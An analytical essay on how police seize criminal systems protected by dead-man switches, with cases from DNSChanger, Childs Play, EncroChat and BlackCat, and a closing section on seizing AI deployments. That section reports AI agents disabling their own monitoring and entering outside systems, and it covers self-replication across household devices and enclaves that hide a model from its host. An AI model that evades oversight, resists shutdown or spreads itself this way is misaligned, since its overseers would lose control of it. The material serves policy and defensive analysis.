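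If the FBI had simply seized the servers, infected computers would have had nowhere to look up addresses, and to their owners the internet would have seemed to stop working. As far as anyone has reported, the gang didn't design this as a trigger, but it would have had the same effect as a dead-man switch with almost no grace period. IEEE Spectrum's *Will You Lose Your Internet Connection on the 9th of July?* reported that the original plan was to shut the servers down very quickly, which might have disconnected about four million people.

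Estimates of the number of infected computers differ widely. Paul Vixie, the founder of ISC, gave a figure of half a million. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that the security firm Internet Identity estimated more than three million in early 2012, including at least 500,000 in the United States. Even the lower figure was too high for an unannounced shutdown, since some of the computers belonged to government agencies and large companies.

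### One night in New York

Vixie installed the replacement servers himself and described the night in CircleID's *DNS Changer* (2012). The team couldn't finish its plan beforehand because nobody could examine the gang's equipment closely until its owners were in custody. Vixie then needed a couple of hours to work out how the machines were connected and move the first group of victims to ISC's two servers. Moving and testing the rest took a couple more. It wasn't safe to switch off the gang's equipment until this was done, at about 7 am.

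According to Route Fifty's *DNSChanger servers shut down, Internet survives* (2012), the replacement servers answered at the gang's own internet addresses. Nobody therefore had to change a setting on any victim's computer. Moving people in groups was also prudent because, if the first group had lost its connection, Vixie could have switched it back to the old servers while he looked for the fault, without affecting the other victims.

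Covertly copying the servers, as Icelandic police did with Silk Road's, might have saved Vixie the first two hours, but it could also have warned the gang. The old servers kept working while he studied them, so the delay did the victims very little harm.

### Setting a date to stop

ISC needed a court's permission to run the service. Vixie wrote that no private company could legally do so on the open internet without it. SiliconANGLE (2012) reported that Judge William Pauley had told ISC to switch the servers off on 8 March 2012, although Vixie gave the date as 9 March. The four months until then were for finding the victims and helping them clean their computers.

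Four months wasn't enough. At first, the only sure way to remove the malware was to reinstall Windows, which most people were unwilling to do. In some homes DNSChanger had also altered the router, so the household still depended on ISC's servers even after every computer was clean. Because the replacement servers worked, victims saw no sign that anything was wrong. Vixie thought people had received so many security warnings that they had stopped paying attention.

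Large organisations did better. In early February 2012, half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, still had infections, according to Internet Identity. By 23 February, the number of infected companies had fallen to 94. But hundreds of thousands of victims still depended on the servers in March, and the FBI asked for more time. The judge moved the date to 9 July.

Without the extension, an overnight failure at a hospital or a government office could have harmed people who never had the chance to ignore a warning, and hundreds of thousands of people calling for help at once would have overwhelmed the internet providers. Several readers of Vixie's article still thought the extension was a mistake. One argued that the authorities should allow a week or two for warnings and then switch the servers off, because people who ignore warnings will act only when their connection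 fails, which is probably true of some home users.

As a middle course, Vixie suggested that an internet provider could run its own replacement server and cut off infected customers in small batches, so that they would call for help. He opposed providers offering the replacement permanently, because the computers would stay infected.

On 9 July ISC switched the servers off, and little happened. A few hours later a spokesman for Verizon, one of the largest American providers, told Route Fifty that the company had seen nothing significant, even though as many as 10,000 of its customers were thought to be infected. But Verizon was sending infected customers to a page that explained the problem and offered ways to fix it, so the lack of disruption doesn't show that the remaining victims could manage without the signal. A week later, Internet News' *U.S. Internet Providers Continuing to Deliver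 DNS Changer DNS Services* (2012) reported that Verizon, AT&T, CenturyLink and Cox were still redirecting affected users to keep them online.

So the deadline mostly moved the job from ISC to the providers. That was still an improvement, because each provider could identify and contact its customers, while ISC saw only their internet addresses.

Vixie also worried that other criminals could recapture many of the victims if they took over the old addresses, because computers that still sent their lookups there would trust whoever answered. A team that ends a substitute service should therefore keep control of its address for as long as devices are likely to contact it.

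### The monthly post on Childs Play

The operator of Childs Play, a Tor forum where people shared child sexual abuse material, posted a monthly all-clear message that had to include an illegal image. He assumed that police officers would not be allowed to publish one, so a missing or incomplete post would warn members that he was no longer in charge.

In early October 2016, American authorities arrested two of the site's administrators in Virginia, including its operator, Benjamin Faulkner, a Canadian who used the name WarHead. Both men gave up access to the site, and the US Department of Homeland Security passed it to Taskforce Argos, a police unit in Queensland, Australia. According to DW's *Norway paper* (2017), the unit had a legal advantage over most Western forces because its officers could commit some offences in pursuit of criminals. Officers moved the forum to a server in Sydney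 and spent eleven months posting as WarHead, including posting images.

The operator had tried to authenticate his message by making it illegal to send. This works only if the law forbids whoever takes over from sending it, and cooperating police forces can choose the country with the loosest law. Queensland closely regulates such undercover operations but allows them.

*Avsløringen av verdens største overgrepsforum*, by the VG journalists Høydal, Stangvik and Hansen (2017), explains how the Norwegian newspaper uncovered the operation. The journalists had been downloading the forum's text since late 2016 and noticed that WarHead posted far less from around the beginning of October, and that his behaviour seemed to change. They also found that the forum's software fetched members' profile pictures over the open internet instead of through Tor, which revealed the server's address. The hosting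 company's records led them to the police.

WarHead's monthly posts continued after his arrest, but his everyday activity didn't match what it had been before. Any member who had kept the old posts could have compared the two. Police who take over an account should check both how often the person usually writes and which messages he has promised to send.

News of the arrest was another risk. Argos investigator Paul Griffiths told VG that people who knew the two men were meeting would search the news for reports of their arrest. A local newspaper named both men on 5 October, but apparently nobody on the forum connected them with its administrators.

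VG learned in January 2017 that the police were running the site. It agreed not to publish until the police closed the site, which they did on 13 September. Techdirt's *Australian Police Ran A Dark Web Child Porn Site For Eleven Months* suggested that the police might have closed it only because VG had found them. That is possible, but the timing doesn't support it, since the site stayed open for almost eight months after VG first confronted the officers.

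### Whether eleven months was justified

The forum grew while the police ran it. According to VG's count, as reported by Techdirt, the number of images rose from about 3,000 to more than 12,000, and one thread started two weeks after the takeover had 770,617 views by August 2017. The site had more than a million registered accounts, but estimates suggest that fewer than 5,000 were active. If only those accounts had opened the thread, each would have viewed it more than 150 times on average, so the count must include many repeat visits or visits from accounts the estimates left out. The count is a poor measure of how many people saw the images, though every view took place on a police server.

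The forum was already growing quickly in the summer of 2016, and some of its members would have gone to other forums if the police had closed it that October. The police were still responsible for a fast, reliable site where people added some 9,000 images. Keeping up the signal took only about eleven posts, but most of the harm came from the hosting those posts made possible. A team deciding whether to send a signal should count that harm too.

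The operation helped investigators identify nearly 1,000 suspects, a figure that seems to combine lists from different countries. Argos told VG that it had 60 to 90 people on its target list, and police in another country that VG didn't name had a list of nearly 900. Canadian police rescued more than a dozen children and passed 100 cases to other countries, according to DW.

VG reached some of the people in the images through their lawyers. The mother of one American victim was shocked that the police had been running the forum when people shared images of her daughter there. Some other victims took a more pragmatic view. UNICEF and Amnesty International argued that police who share such images violate children's rights, and UNICEF called the practice a clear breach of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child.

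The officers replied that the operation had led to children being rescued and abusers being imprisoned. They also seem to have argued that they posted only images that were already in circulation. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, objected that police describe the harm differently when they share an image themselves than when other people do. She argued that if sharing an old image again does no harm, then the police don't really believe that all sharing is harmful.

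Hessick is right that the second defence is inconsistent. Courts punish people for passing on old images because each new copy harms the person in it. The police have a better case if they admit the harm and argue that rescuing children outweighs it. But then they have to show that they needed eleven months, and they have published too little for anyone to judge. The rescues might have come mostly from the first few weeks or from the forum's existing records, which a copy would have preserved. The commission that oversees Argos declined to comment, and after weeks of requests Queensland's police minister sent VG the same answer that Argos had already given.

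### How much time is left

None of these three cases involved a switch that would have fired automatically after a set time without a signal. A team that does face one has to work out how much time is left before it fires.

Suppose an operator's machine sends a heartbeat every 24 hours, and the switch fires after 72 hours without one. If the last heartbeat went out *s* hours before the seizure, the team has 72 − *s* hours left. If the team then spends three days moving the system to police servers, as happened with Hansa, and no heartbeat goes out in the meantime, the switch will fire *s* hours before the move is finished.

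| Last heartbeat before the seizure | Time left | What happens during a three-day move |
|---|---|---|
| Moments ago | 72 hours | The switch fires just as the move ends |
| 12 hours ago | 60 hours | The switch fires 12 hours before the end |
| Just under 24 hours ago | 48 hours | The switch fires 24 hours before the end |

A team that seizes the system just before a heartbeat is due therefore has 48 hours until the switch fires, and it must send at least one signal in that time to complete the move. A signal sent at hour 40, for example, restarts the count and keeps the switch from firing until hour 112. The team should still send every signal when it is due, because that leaves about 48 hours to find out why an attempt failed, and because somebody may be watching for missed heartbeats.

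Seizing the system right after a heartbeat gives the team up to 24 hours more than seizing it right before one. In this example, that still isn't enough time for the move, so the team also needs to keep the signal going.

The team may not know the grace period, but old logs can set a lower limit. If the machine once went silent for 30 hours and nothing happened, the grace period was longer than 30 hours. After a seizure 24 hours into the cycle, the team could count on only 6 more hours. The operator may have shortened the grace period since, so the most recent long silence is the best guide.

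People keep less exact schedules than machines. If an operator normally posts between the 3rd and the 9th of the month, a post on the 10th probably won't alarm anyone, while posting at the same minute every month might look odd. With a monthly signal like the one on Childs Play, a team might have several weeks or only a day or two before the next one is due, depending on when it makes the arrest.

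Sending the expected signals stops a dead-man switch from firing but doesn't remove it, so the team has to keep sending them until it has found and disabled the receiving end or the trigger can no longer do damage. Someone has to be responsible for this after the arresting officers move on to other work.

### Who can send the signal

Whether a team can send a signal depends on what the receiver checks.

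| What the receiver checks | What the team needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the message comes from the right address | Control of the address | Coreflood, DNSChanger |
| That the message matches a fixed pattern | A recording of an earlier message | A simple hourly "all is well" |
| That the operator's key signed a fresh message | The key, or a running machine that can use it | Newer botnets that check their commands |
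| That the sender knows what the operator knows | The operator's records or cooperation | Hansa's moderators |

Copying a signal works when the receiver accepts the same message every time. The team records the traffic before the seizure, as the Dutch police did with Hansa's first server, and resends the message afterwards. It should watch several cycles first, because a message that looks the same on Monday and Tuesday may contain a date or a counter.

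A signature can defeat copying because it is valid for only one message. If each message contains something new, such as the time or a number the receiver has just chosen, the team can't reuse a recorded message and needs the key itself to sign new ones.

A machine that sends signed heartbeats automatically must be able to use the key without its owner, so a team that takes over the machine while it is running can copy the key or let the machine keep signing. Cutting the power may make the key inaccessible while the grace period keeps running. The server should therefore normally stay on and connected until the team knows how to send the signal from somewhere else. If the operator signs each message by hand, the key is more likely to be on his laptop, which is another reason to seize the laptop while it is unlocked.

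Some signals need the operator himself, for example because the key needs a passphrase he has never written down or a partner expects to hear his voice. Even an operator who appears to cooperate may leave out a phrase his partners expect, or add one that means he is under arrest. The team may detect this by comparing his message with earlier ones, if it has any, but not if he agreed a warning phrase in private.

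If he refuses, the team has until the end of the grace period to find and disable the receiver. In case that fails, the team should use the same time to finish copying whatever it can reach before an erasure. If the threat is a leak, it can warn the people whose data would come out, so that they can change passwords, move money or, if the data would put them in danger, leave home.

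## What happened when EncroChat and BlackCat noticed

Hansa's users learned that the police were running the market only when the police told them. EncroChat, which sold encrypted phones, and the ransomware gang BlackCat both discovered the operations against them while they were still under way. EncroChat tried to repair its phones and then shut down its whole network. BlackCat took back its website and told its affiliates they could attack hospitals.

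### From EncroChat's servers to its phones

EncroChat sold modified Android phones on subscription for thousands of dollars a year. It removed the camera, microphone and GPS, and the phones could send encrypted messages only to each other. French authorities estimated that more than 90% of its French customers were engaged in crime, according to Vice's *How Police Secretly Took Over a Global Phone Network for Organized Crime*.

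The messages passed through servers that EncroChat rented from the hosting company OVH in Roubaix, France. *The Case of Encrochat* (Albrecht, Park and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the operation from French warrants, court cases and old internet records. In December 2018, a French court authorised the police to copy the servers, which they did in January and October 2019. As far as anyone has reported, EncroChat didn't notice. Its servers were virtual machines, which run as software on the host's hardware, so the police probably didn't have to pull out a drive or interrupt the service.

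Most of the copied servers had encrypted disks, but a few did not, including some that helped the others unlock automatically. With technical help from Europol, investigators recovered the password "theskeletonkey", which protected one of the machines. Albrecht and his colleagues found that cracking software with a well-known list of leaked passwords guesses it in a hundredth of a second.

The copies contained customer and payment records, and backups of notes that users kept on their phones. The notes had passwords of at least 15 characters, and the police cracked 981 of 7,582. The phones encrypted each message before sending it, so the police could not read the messages from the servers and had to get into the phones.

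The police used EncroChat's update servers to send software to its customers' phones. *A Real-World Law-Enforcement Hack* (Albrecht, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that EncroChat both made the phones and ran the service, so whoever controlled its updates could send new software to its customers. Android rejects a new version of an app unless it is signed with the same key as the old one. In 2024 the researchers didn't know whether the police had obtained EncroChat's key, and this is still unclear.

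In early 2020 the court authorised the hack, ordered OVH to redirect the phones' update requests to the police, and barred the company from interfering. At 5:15 pm on 1 April, the police put their malware on the update servers. The malware first sent the police everything stored on a phone and then a copy of each new message. It reached at least 20,000 phones.

At 12:01 on 1 April, the public record of which company handled lookups for encrochat.ch switched to Gandi, a provider the court had ordered to redirect the domain's traffic. It switched back at 23:01. The researchers couldn't explain the change, but a company that monitored its own domain records would have had a warning within hours. EncroChat found out two months later, because a feature on its phones had stopped working.

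### The wipe code that stopped working

In May 2020 some EncroChat users complained that the code for wiping their phones did nothing. An EncroChat associate told Vice that the company first suspected forgotten codes or wrong settings. In June it tracked down one of the faulty phones, an X2 model, and found malware on it. The malware hid itself, interfered with the wipe code, recorded the screen-lock password and copied data from apps.

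The police had a good reason to disable the wipe code, since a suspect could otherwise use it during an arrest. Nobody has explained publicly whether they disabled it deliberately or as a side effect, but it revealed the operation. Users have no reason to look for a hidden program, but anyone who enters a wipe code will notice if the phone doesn't erase itself. The operation was also causing many arrests, and people are more likely to enter the code when somebody they work with has just been arrested.

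The number of phones made discovery likely even if very few people used the code. Suppose that 20,000 phones carry the malware, that one owner in a thousand tries the code in a given week, and that each failure has a 2% chance of leading the company to examine a phone. That gives 20 failures a week. With these invented figures, the company has a 33% chance of finding the malware in the first week and a 96% chance within eight weeks.

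If the wipe code had worked, the police would have lost less evidence than it seems, because they already had the messages. They would still have lost the phone's contents as evidence of who had been using it. As a compromise, they could have disabled the code only on the phones of people they were about to arrest. They could also have kept an infected phone in a laboratory and tried every feature on it to see what users saw.

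The arrests were another warning, though one British dealer, whom Vice calls Mark, apparently didn't suspect his phone. He wrote that he was "baffled how they got on all my guys". The police could hardly have avoided arrests altogether, since some of the messages were about planned murders. But they could give each arrest another plausible explanation, as German police did when they used a piracy case to arrest Hansa's administrators.

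### The patch and the second attack

Within two days of finding the malware, EncroChat sent its X2 phones an update that restored the wipe code and reported back on the infection. The police attacked again almost immediately, with malware that could now change the screen-lock password as well as record it. In June a French court extended the operation to a second update address. The researchers don't know what that address was for, but the police may have targeted it because EncroChat had switched its phones there for updates.

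EncroChat then turned to KPN, the Dutch telecoms company that supplied its SIM cards. According to the associate, KPN blocked the connection to the attackers' servers. EncroChat also temporarily cut off its phones' mobile service. It had another update ready, but couldn't rule out that it also carried the malware. When service resumed, KPN removed the block and the attackers could reach the phones again. EncroChat suspected that KPN was working with the authorities, and KPN declined to comment. This account comes only from EncroChat's side.

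On 12 June, EncroChat told its customers that government entities had seized its domains, and advised them to switch off their phones and physically dispose of them. It then shut down the network.

That message was a panic command that thousands of people could carry out by hand. By then the police had been collecting messages for 72 days, so the second attack put little uncollected evidence at risk. If their case had depended on seizing the phones later, the message would have been a disaster for them. They had probably hoped to continue, since the court had recently renewed their permission for another four months.

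EncroChat told customers that the compromise had lasted about 30 minutes and affected about half of its phones in Europe, but it had lasted more than ten weeks. Customers who believed the 30-minute figure would have thought their April messages were safe. The company may have meant only the last attack, or it may have been playing down the damage, so investigators can't rely on a target's public statements to work out how much it knows.

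By 2023 the operation had led to 6,558 arrests, and authorities had seized or frozen nearly €900 million, according to Eurojust figures quoted in the journal eucrim's legal chronology *EncroChat*.

### Arguments over the evidence

France has kept the details of the hack secret, and defendants across Europe have argued that they can't challenge evidence without knowing how the police obtained it. So far most courts have admitted the evidence.

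The French Constitutional Council upheld the secrecy rules in April 2022, relying partly on a safeguard that requires a technical official to certify that decrypted material is genuine. In March 2023 the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, decided that the certificate rule didn't apply to EncroChat because the police had captured the messages in readable form and so, in the court's view, hadn't decrypted anything. That makes sense technically, but it left defendants without a safeguard that had helped to justify the secrecy.

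In Britain, lawyers disputed where the messages were when the malware copied them. British law generally keeps intercepted communications out of court but allows material taken from a device's storage. Defence lawyers argued that the police had intercepted the messages, as Computer Weekly reported, but the Court of Appeal allowed the evidence. Challenges continue on narrower points. In February 2026 the same court dismissed the appeal of Danyal Aziz, who had wanted his trial postponed because he had no expert evidence, according to *James Bide-Thomas and Sebastian Walker successfully resist Encrochat appeal* (2026), a notice from 36 Group, the prosecuting barristers' chambers.

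The highest Dutch and German courts have also accepted EncroChat evidence. Computer Weekly's *German court finds hacked EncroChat phone evidence inadmissible* describes a ruling that excluded such evidence, but Germany's top courts have not changed their position. In 2025 they applied much the same reasoning to ANOM, a phone service the FBI had secretly run, according to *What remains of the ordre public in transnational surveillance*.

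The EU's Court of Justice ruled in April 2024 that a prosecutor doesn't need a judge's order to ask another country for data it already holds. The court also limited how far the receiving country can question the way the data was collected. National courts may still have to exclude evidence that a defendant can't effectively comment on.

It is unclear which court, if any, will review what the French police did. In June 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal ruled that a man prosecuted in Germany had no right to a French review of the evidence against him. Three months later the European Court of Human Rights dismissed a complaint by two people accused in Britain because they hadn't gone to the French courts first. The two decisions, both listed in a Computer Weekly timeline, seem to send foreign defendants to French courts that won't hear them.

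The Court of Cassation put this problem to the EU court in September 2025, in a case about Sky ECC, another encrypted phone service whose messages French police had intercepted. France, Sweden and the Czech Republic opposed giving foreign defendants the right to bring a challenge in France, while Estonia and the European Commission supported it, according to Joint Defense Team's *SkyECC before the CJEU* (2026), a page by lawyers who brought the case.

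The defendants have recently had some success. Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the EU court, concluded that people prosecuted abroad should in principle be able to challenge the interception before a French judge, as Crimesite's *Advocaat-generaal EU-hof* (2026) reported on 5 December. He did not find the hack unlawful. The court often follows such advice but has not yet ruled.

Some national courts have already gone further. In October 2026 an Italian court in Catanzaro excluded Sky ECC evidence because the defendants couldn't challenge the hack anywhere. According to a defence lawyer's press release, APA-OTS's *Verfassungsgerichtshof* (2026), Austria's Constitutional Court ruled the same month that foreign chat records are usable only if collecting them didn't violate Austrian fundamental rights. Austria's Supreme Court now has to apply that test to Sky ECC, ANOM and EncroChat.

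EncroChat evidence is therefore still usable in most of Europe, more than six years after the hack. But if the EU court agrees with Biondi, French judges may have to examine the method at the request of people convicted elsewhere. It isn't clear whether defence lawyers would see the technical details, or what would happen to foreign convictions if a French judge found a violation.

### The FBI's keys to BlackCat's sites

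The FBI's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2023) describes how the bureau got inside BlackCat. An informant responded to the gang's public advertisement for affiliates, satisfactorily answered some questions about breaking into networks, and received a login for the affiliates' control panel. Agents then explored the panel under a separate warrant and learned how the gang managed each attack.

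At some point the FBI also collected the key pairs for 946 of BlackCat's Tor sites. These included control panels, private pages for negotiating with victims, and the site where the gang published stolen data. The Record noted that the agent didn't explain how the FBI obtained the keys. An affiliate's login probably wouldn't have been enough to get them, since affiliates had no need for the private keys to other people's negotiation pages.

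The FBI had also developed a tool to unlock victims' files. By 19 December it had offered the tool to more than 500 victims and helped dozens use it, saving several from ransom demands totaling about $68 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Disrupts Prolific ALPHV/Blackcat Ransomware Variant*.

The public part of the operation went less smoothly. Sophos' *Law Enforcement Takes Action Against ALPHV/BlackCat Ransomware* gives most of the dates.

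| Date in December 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 | BlackCat's sites go offline |
| 11 | The main leak site returns and sends visitors to a new address. The FBI applies for a warrant to share the keys within law enforcement |
| 13 | The gang posts its first victim at the new address |
| 19 | The FBI puts a seizure notice on the old sites. Hours later the gang posts its own reply there |

BlackCat blamed the outage on faulty equipment, according to Krebs on Security (2023). It may have believed this at first, but its move to a new address suggests it soon stopped trusting the old one. By the time the FBI posted its notice, the gang had been publishing elsewhere for six days.

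### Why both sides could post at one address

Tor directs visitors to a site using a signed notice, stored in a directory spread across many computers in the Tor network. If two people have the site's private key, both can sign a valid notice, and the directory uses the newest one.

The FBI had copied the key, but BlackCat still had it too. When the FBI published a notice, visitors reached the FBI's page, until the gang published a newer notice that sent them to its own. For a while, some people saw the gang's message while others, including reporters at The Record, still saw the FBI's, probably because their software had fetched different notices.

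Police don't have this problem with an ordinary domain, because a court can have the previous owner locked out, as happened with Coreflood. Tor has no registry, so police securely control an address only if nobody else has its key, or if anyone who does isn't free to use it. In the Hansa case, Dutch police had both administrators in custody, but the FBI had announced no arrests when it posted its notice.

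Steven Murdoch, a security professor at University College London and a long-standing member of the Tor Project, explained the options in The Record's *AlphV claims to have ‘unseized’ its darkweb domain from the FBI*. Either side could publish notices more often than the other, but competing aggressively might make the site unreachable and perhaps disrupt other Tor sites. The FBI could also use its key to secretly place itself between visitors and the gang's server. Murdoch advised visitors never to return to the old address.

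That advice helped the FBI, which couldn't keep the address but could make it too dangerous for the gang's affiliates to use. A police force that wants only this effect doesn't need to win control of the address. But if it wants a seizure notice to show that it is in charge, it shouldn't put the notice where the gang can replace it. Tim Mitchell, a researcher at the security company Secureworks, told Infosecurity Magazine that the police might avoid a long back-and-forth because it could make the operation look ineffective.

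### Was the threat to hospitals real?

In its reply of 19 December, BlackCat removed all its rules for affiliates except the ban on attacking Russia and nearby countries. It said they could now attack hospitals and nuclear power plants. It also raised the affiliates' share of each ransom to 90%, from the usual 60–80%, and said that victims would no longer get discounts. It claimed that because of the FBI, more than 3,000 victims would never receive their decryption keys. The Justice Department had counted a little over 1,000 victims, so the gang was probably exaggerating, although many victims never report an attack.

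The security company Arete thought the new rules were mostly for show. Arete reported in *ALPHV/BlackCat Disruption* that affiliates were still negotiating and offering discounts in the weeks after the announcement, so at least one of the rules was not being enforced. Attacking hospitals would also bring more police attention, which was bad for business. Other analysts pointed out that BlackCat had attacked healthcare before and affiliates mostly attack whatever network they can get into.

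The US government reached a different conclusion. In the 27 February 2024 advisory update described earlier, CISA and its partners judged that the gang's post was likely why healthcare was the most common sector among the nearly 70 leaked victims.

These two assessments conflict less than they seem to. Arete's direct evidence covered discounts and ended in mid-January, when the new leak site listed just over 20 victims. Arete wrote that it was too soon to know whether attacks on hospitals would increase. The government had about six more weeks of data, and its data covered attacks on hospitals, which matter more here than discounts.

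But the government didn't publish the figures needed to check its conclusion. The advisory doesn't give healthcare's share of victims before or after December. Healthcare could be the "most common" sector with 15 of the 70 victims or with 40. When CISA (2024) announced the update, it made the stronger claim that affiliates were "primarily targeting" healthcare, but the advisory's figures don't establish that most victims were in healthcare.

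If healthcare had made up 12% of BlackCat's victims before the operation (an invented figure), about 8 of the next 70 would be in healthcare without any change in behaviour. Chance alone would produce 14 or more only about 4% of the time, so 20 would be good evidence of a shift, but 10 would be almost none. ThreatDown's *ALPHV is singling out healthcare sector, say FBI and CISA* describes the gang's specific focus on healthcare as fairly new, but it was commenting on the same advisory, so its view is only partly independent.

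BlackCat's leak site listed nearly 700 victims from November 2021 to November 2023, or about 28 a month. The nearly 70 victims in the ten or so weeks after mid-December work out to about 29 a month. The gang may have been faster than its average just before the operation, so the similar rates don't prove that the FBI had no effect. But they suggest that affiliates kept working, and that any shift towards hospitals happened while the total number of attacks stayed fairly normal.

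Counting victims also treats every attack as equal. In February 2024 a BlackCat affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims and payments for much of the US health system, and pharmacies and hospitals across the country had trouble getting paid. That attack probably did more harm than the attacks on all the small clinics on the leak site combined. Nobody has shown that the affiliate chose the target because of the December post, but under the old rules the gang would have had a reason to disown the attack.

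The reprisal was probably partly real. The administrator wanted to keep his affiliates and save face. Arete was right that he didn't enforce everything he announced, but lifting a ban requires no enforcement. Some affiliates who had avoided hospitals could now attack them without losing access to BlackCat's software. The FBI had saved many victims from paying, so the operation may still have prevented more harm than it caused, but any estimate should count the harm to hospitals.

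BlackCat closed in March 2024 after an affiliate accused it of keeping the ransom from the Change Healthcare attack. In February 2024, police led by Britain's National Crime Agency had seized the sites of LockBit, a rival gang that had tried to recruit BlackCat's affiliates in December 2023. LockBit returned at new addresses within a week, whereas BlackCat had also fought over its old one. The people running both gangs were still free, so the seizures delayed them and damaged affiliates' trust in them but didn't stop them from starting again.

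### What to do once the target has noticed

The police can sometimes see that a target is becoming suspicious before it says anything in public. How they should respond depends on how much the target has worked out.

| What the police could see | What it probably meant | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| EncroChat users complained about the wipe code in May | Something was broken, but nobody suspected the police | Withdraw, at least by repairing the code |
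| EncroChat sent an unplanned update in June | The company had found the malware | Escalate, or finish and make arrests |
| BlackCat's site sent visitors to a new address | The gang still had its key and no longer trusted its old servers | Finish at once |
| Hansa's first servers went quiet | The administrators had moved the market | Withdraw and find the new servers |

Withdrawing works only while the target still has an innocent explanation for what it has noticed. In May 2020 EncroChat thought its customers were making mistakes. If the police had quietly restored the wipe code then, the company might never have examined a phone. A month later it had a sample of the malware, and removing the malware from every other phone would not have hidden the intrusion. The police must also be able to find the target again. The Dutch police could risk losing track of Hansa's servers because they had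 a bitcoin address to watch.

Escalating is most attractive when the police still have something to gain and the target can do little harm. EncroChat could shut itself down and tell users to destroy their phones, but by then the police had copied the messages. Retadup's creators could have responded by installing ransomware on hundreds of thousands of computers, so escalating against them would have been reckless unless the police could cut them off almost instantly.

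Finishing the operation at once is often safest, but the team has to be ready before anything looks wrong. After the AlphaBay server crashed, police in Bangkok could move early because they had already planned the arrest. The FBI's warrant application for sharing BlackCat's keys was dated 11 December, four days after the gang's sites went offline. Other legal papers may have been ready sooner, but a team should have every warrant it expects to need before its first visible move.

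An agency that seizes a system should also prepare for reprisals. The FBI had prepared for one kind with its decryption tool, which helped victims whose keys the gang might withhold. It could also have prepared for attacks on hospitals by having a warning ready to send on the day the seizure notice went up. BlackCat named hospitals as targets on 19 December. Ten weeks later, a public CISA advisory linked the gang's post to attacks on healthcare.

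## What changes when the protected system is an AI deployment

The BlackCat ransomware group took hours to respond to the FBI's seizure notice. Software can respond in seconds, and an AI system may have no person behind it for police to arrest. But a large AI model needs expensive computers that are hard to hide, and investigators who obtain a copy can test how it behaves.

An AI deployment consists of the model weights, the computers that run them, and ordinary programs that pass requests to the model and carry out the instructions in its output. When those programs let the model use tools and pursue a goal over many steps, people call the result an AI agent. The deployment also needs credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to its hosting account, money and other services.

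No one has reported police having to seize a protected AI deployment, so the rest of this section is mostly inference from the criminal cases and from what researchers and companies have published about AI agents.

### Who holds the credentials

If a person holds the credentials, the AI model is a service he runs, much as Ulbricht ran a market. Police can arrest him and log in as him. If an AI agent holds them, it can go on renting computers, moving money and sending heartbeats after the person who started it is in prison. An operator might also give the agent a copy of the credentials and keep his own access. Arresting him would then remove only one of two operators, and police might not know about the other.

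*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists incidents in which AI agents entered or tried to enter outside systems, including an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June 2026. Agents can also interfere with the safeguards around them, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). When OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models in late September, no seizure was needed because the company controlled the computers and wanted to stop.

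Self-supporting AI agents are still a projection. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that AI systems may soon be able to earn enough to keep themselves running without people, but acknowledges that today's agents depend on computing power and tools that a human operator provides. Investigators can look for that operator, even if arresting them wouldn't stop the agent.

Police may not know at first whether they are dealing with a person or software. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants, playing senior US security officials, responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to find out who was behind the attack, and police would face the same question on a smaller scale. An account that is active around the clock at a steady pace is probably run by software, although the Dutch officers who ran Hansa in shifts would have shown much the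 same pattern.

| Police method | A person holds the credentials | An agent holds the credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing the host | Works, and is easier if the model is large | Works for a large model, but may fail for small ones on many devices |
| Covert copying | Works unless an enclave hides the contents | Works unless an enclave hides the contents |
| Arrest and live capture | Works, though some keys can't be copied | Fails, so police have to revoke the credentials instead |
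| Covert takeover | Works unless somebody checks which program is running | Untested, and depends on controlling everything the agent can observe |
| Substitute server | Works if devices accept its answers | Works if devices accept its answers, but the agent may look for them elsewhere |
| Unplugging | Stops the model until the operator restarts it | Stops only the copies on those machines |

### Finding the computers

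A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter needs one byte. Models usually run on specialised chips called accelerators. If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, the model needs at least 13 working together. Few buildings have the power and connections for many of these chips, and the buildings' owners usually know who is paying.

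That gives police an ordinary company to approach, which helped more than anything else in the Retadup case. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down an AI system as technically fairly straightforward if it runs only in data centres, and suggests authorities might locate it through its internet address. If a system has spread widely to personal computers, it is unclear whether shutting it down is feasible.

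The programs behind many agents send each request to an AI company, which runs the model and returns the answer. The company can cut off such an agent by closing its account, but the agent's program would keep its credentials and could switch to another provider. Police might do better to ask for the account's records first, because each request normally contains the agent's instructions and some of its recent work. The provider may therefore already hold much of what a covert copy of the server would show.

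An AI deployment is easier to seize when it needs conspicuous computers, but small models weaken that advantage. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on whether models could copy themselves across cheap household devices. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models with up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the separate steps, but make mistakes when combining them. Stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests, and small ones will reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. A system spread across household devices in this way would have no central point at which to switch it off.

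### Copying a system inside an enclave

The police who copied Silk Road's server needed someone with physical control of the machine. An enclave, a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer, can make that person's help much less useful. According to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), an enclave checks the code before starting it, blocks the host's operating system from accessing the running program's memory, protects incoming data and encrypts what the program stores. According to the same paper, Dhar and colleagues extended this protection in 2024 to the accelerators that run AI models.

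A host that copies such a machine gets data it can't read. Copying the memory, which can defeat ordinary disk encryption, doesn't help either.

Developers have legitimate reasons to use enclaves, such as hiding a customer's data from the owner of a rented computer that runs their agent. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) proposes using an enclave to protect an agent's decision-making code and keys even from the host. Developers have already combined Eliza, an agent-building framework, with Phala Network's enclaves, according to *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025). *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes Turnkey, a commercial service that creates and uses agents' signing keys inside enclaves.

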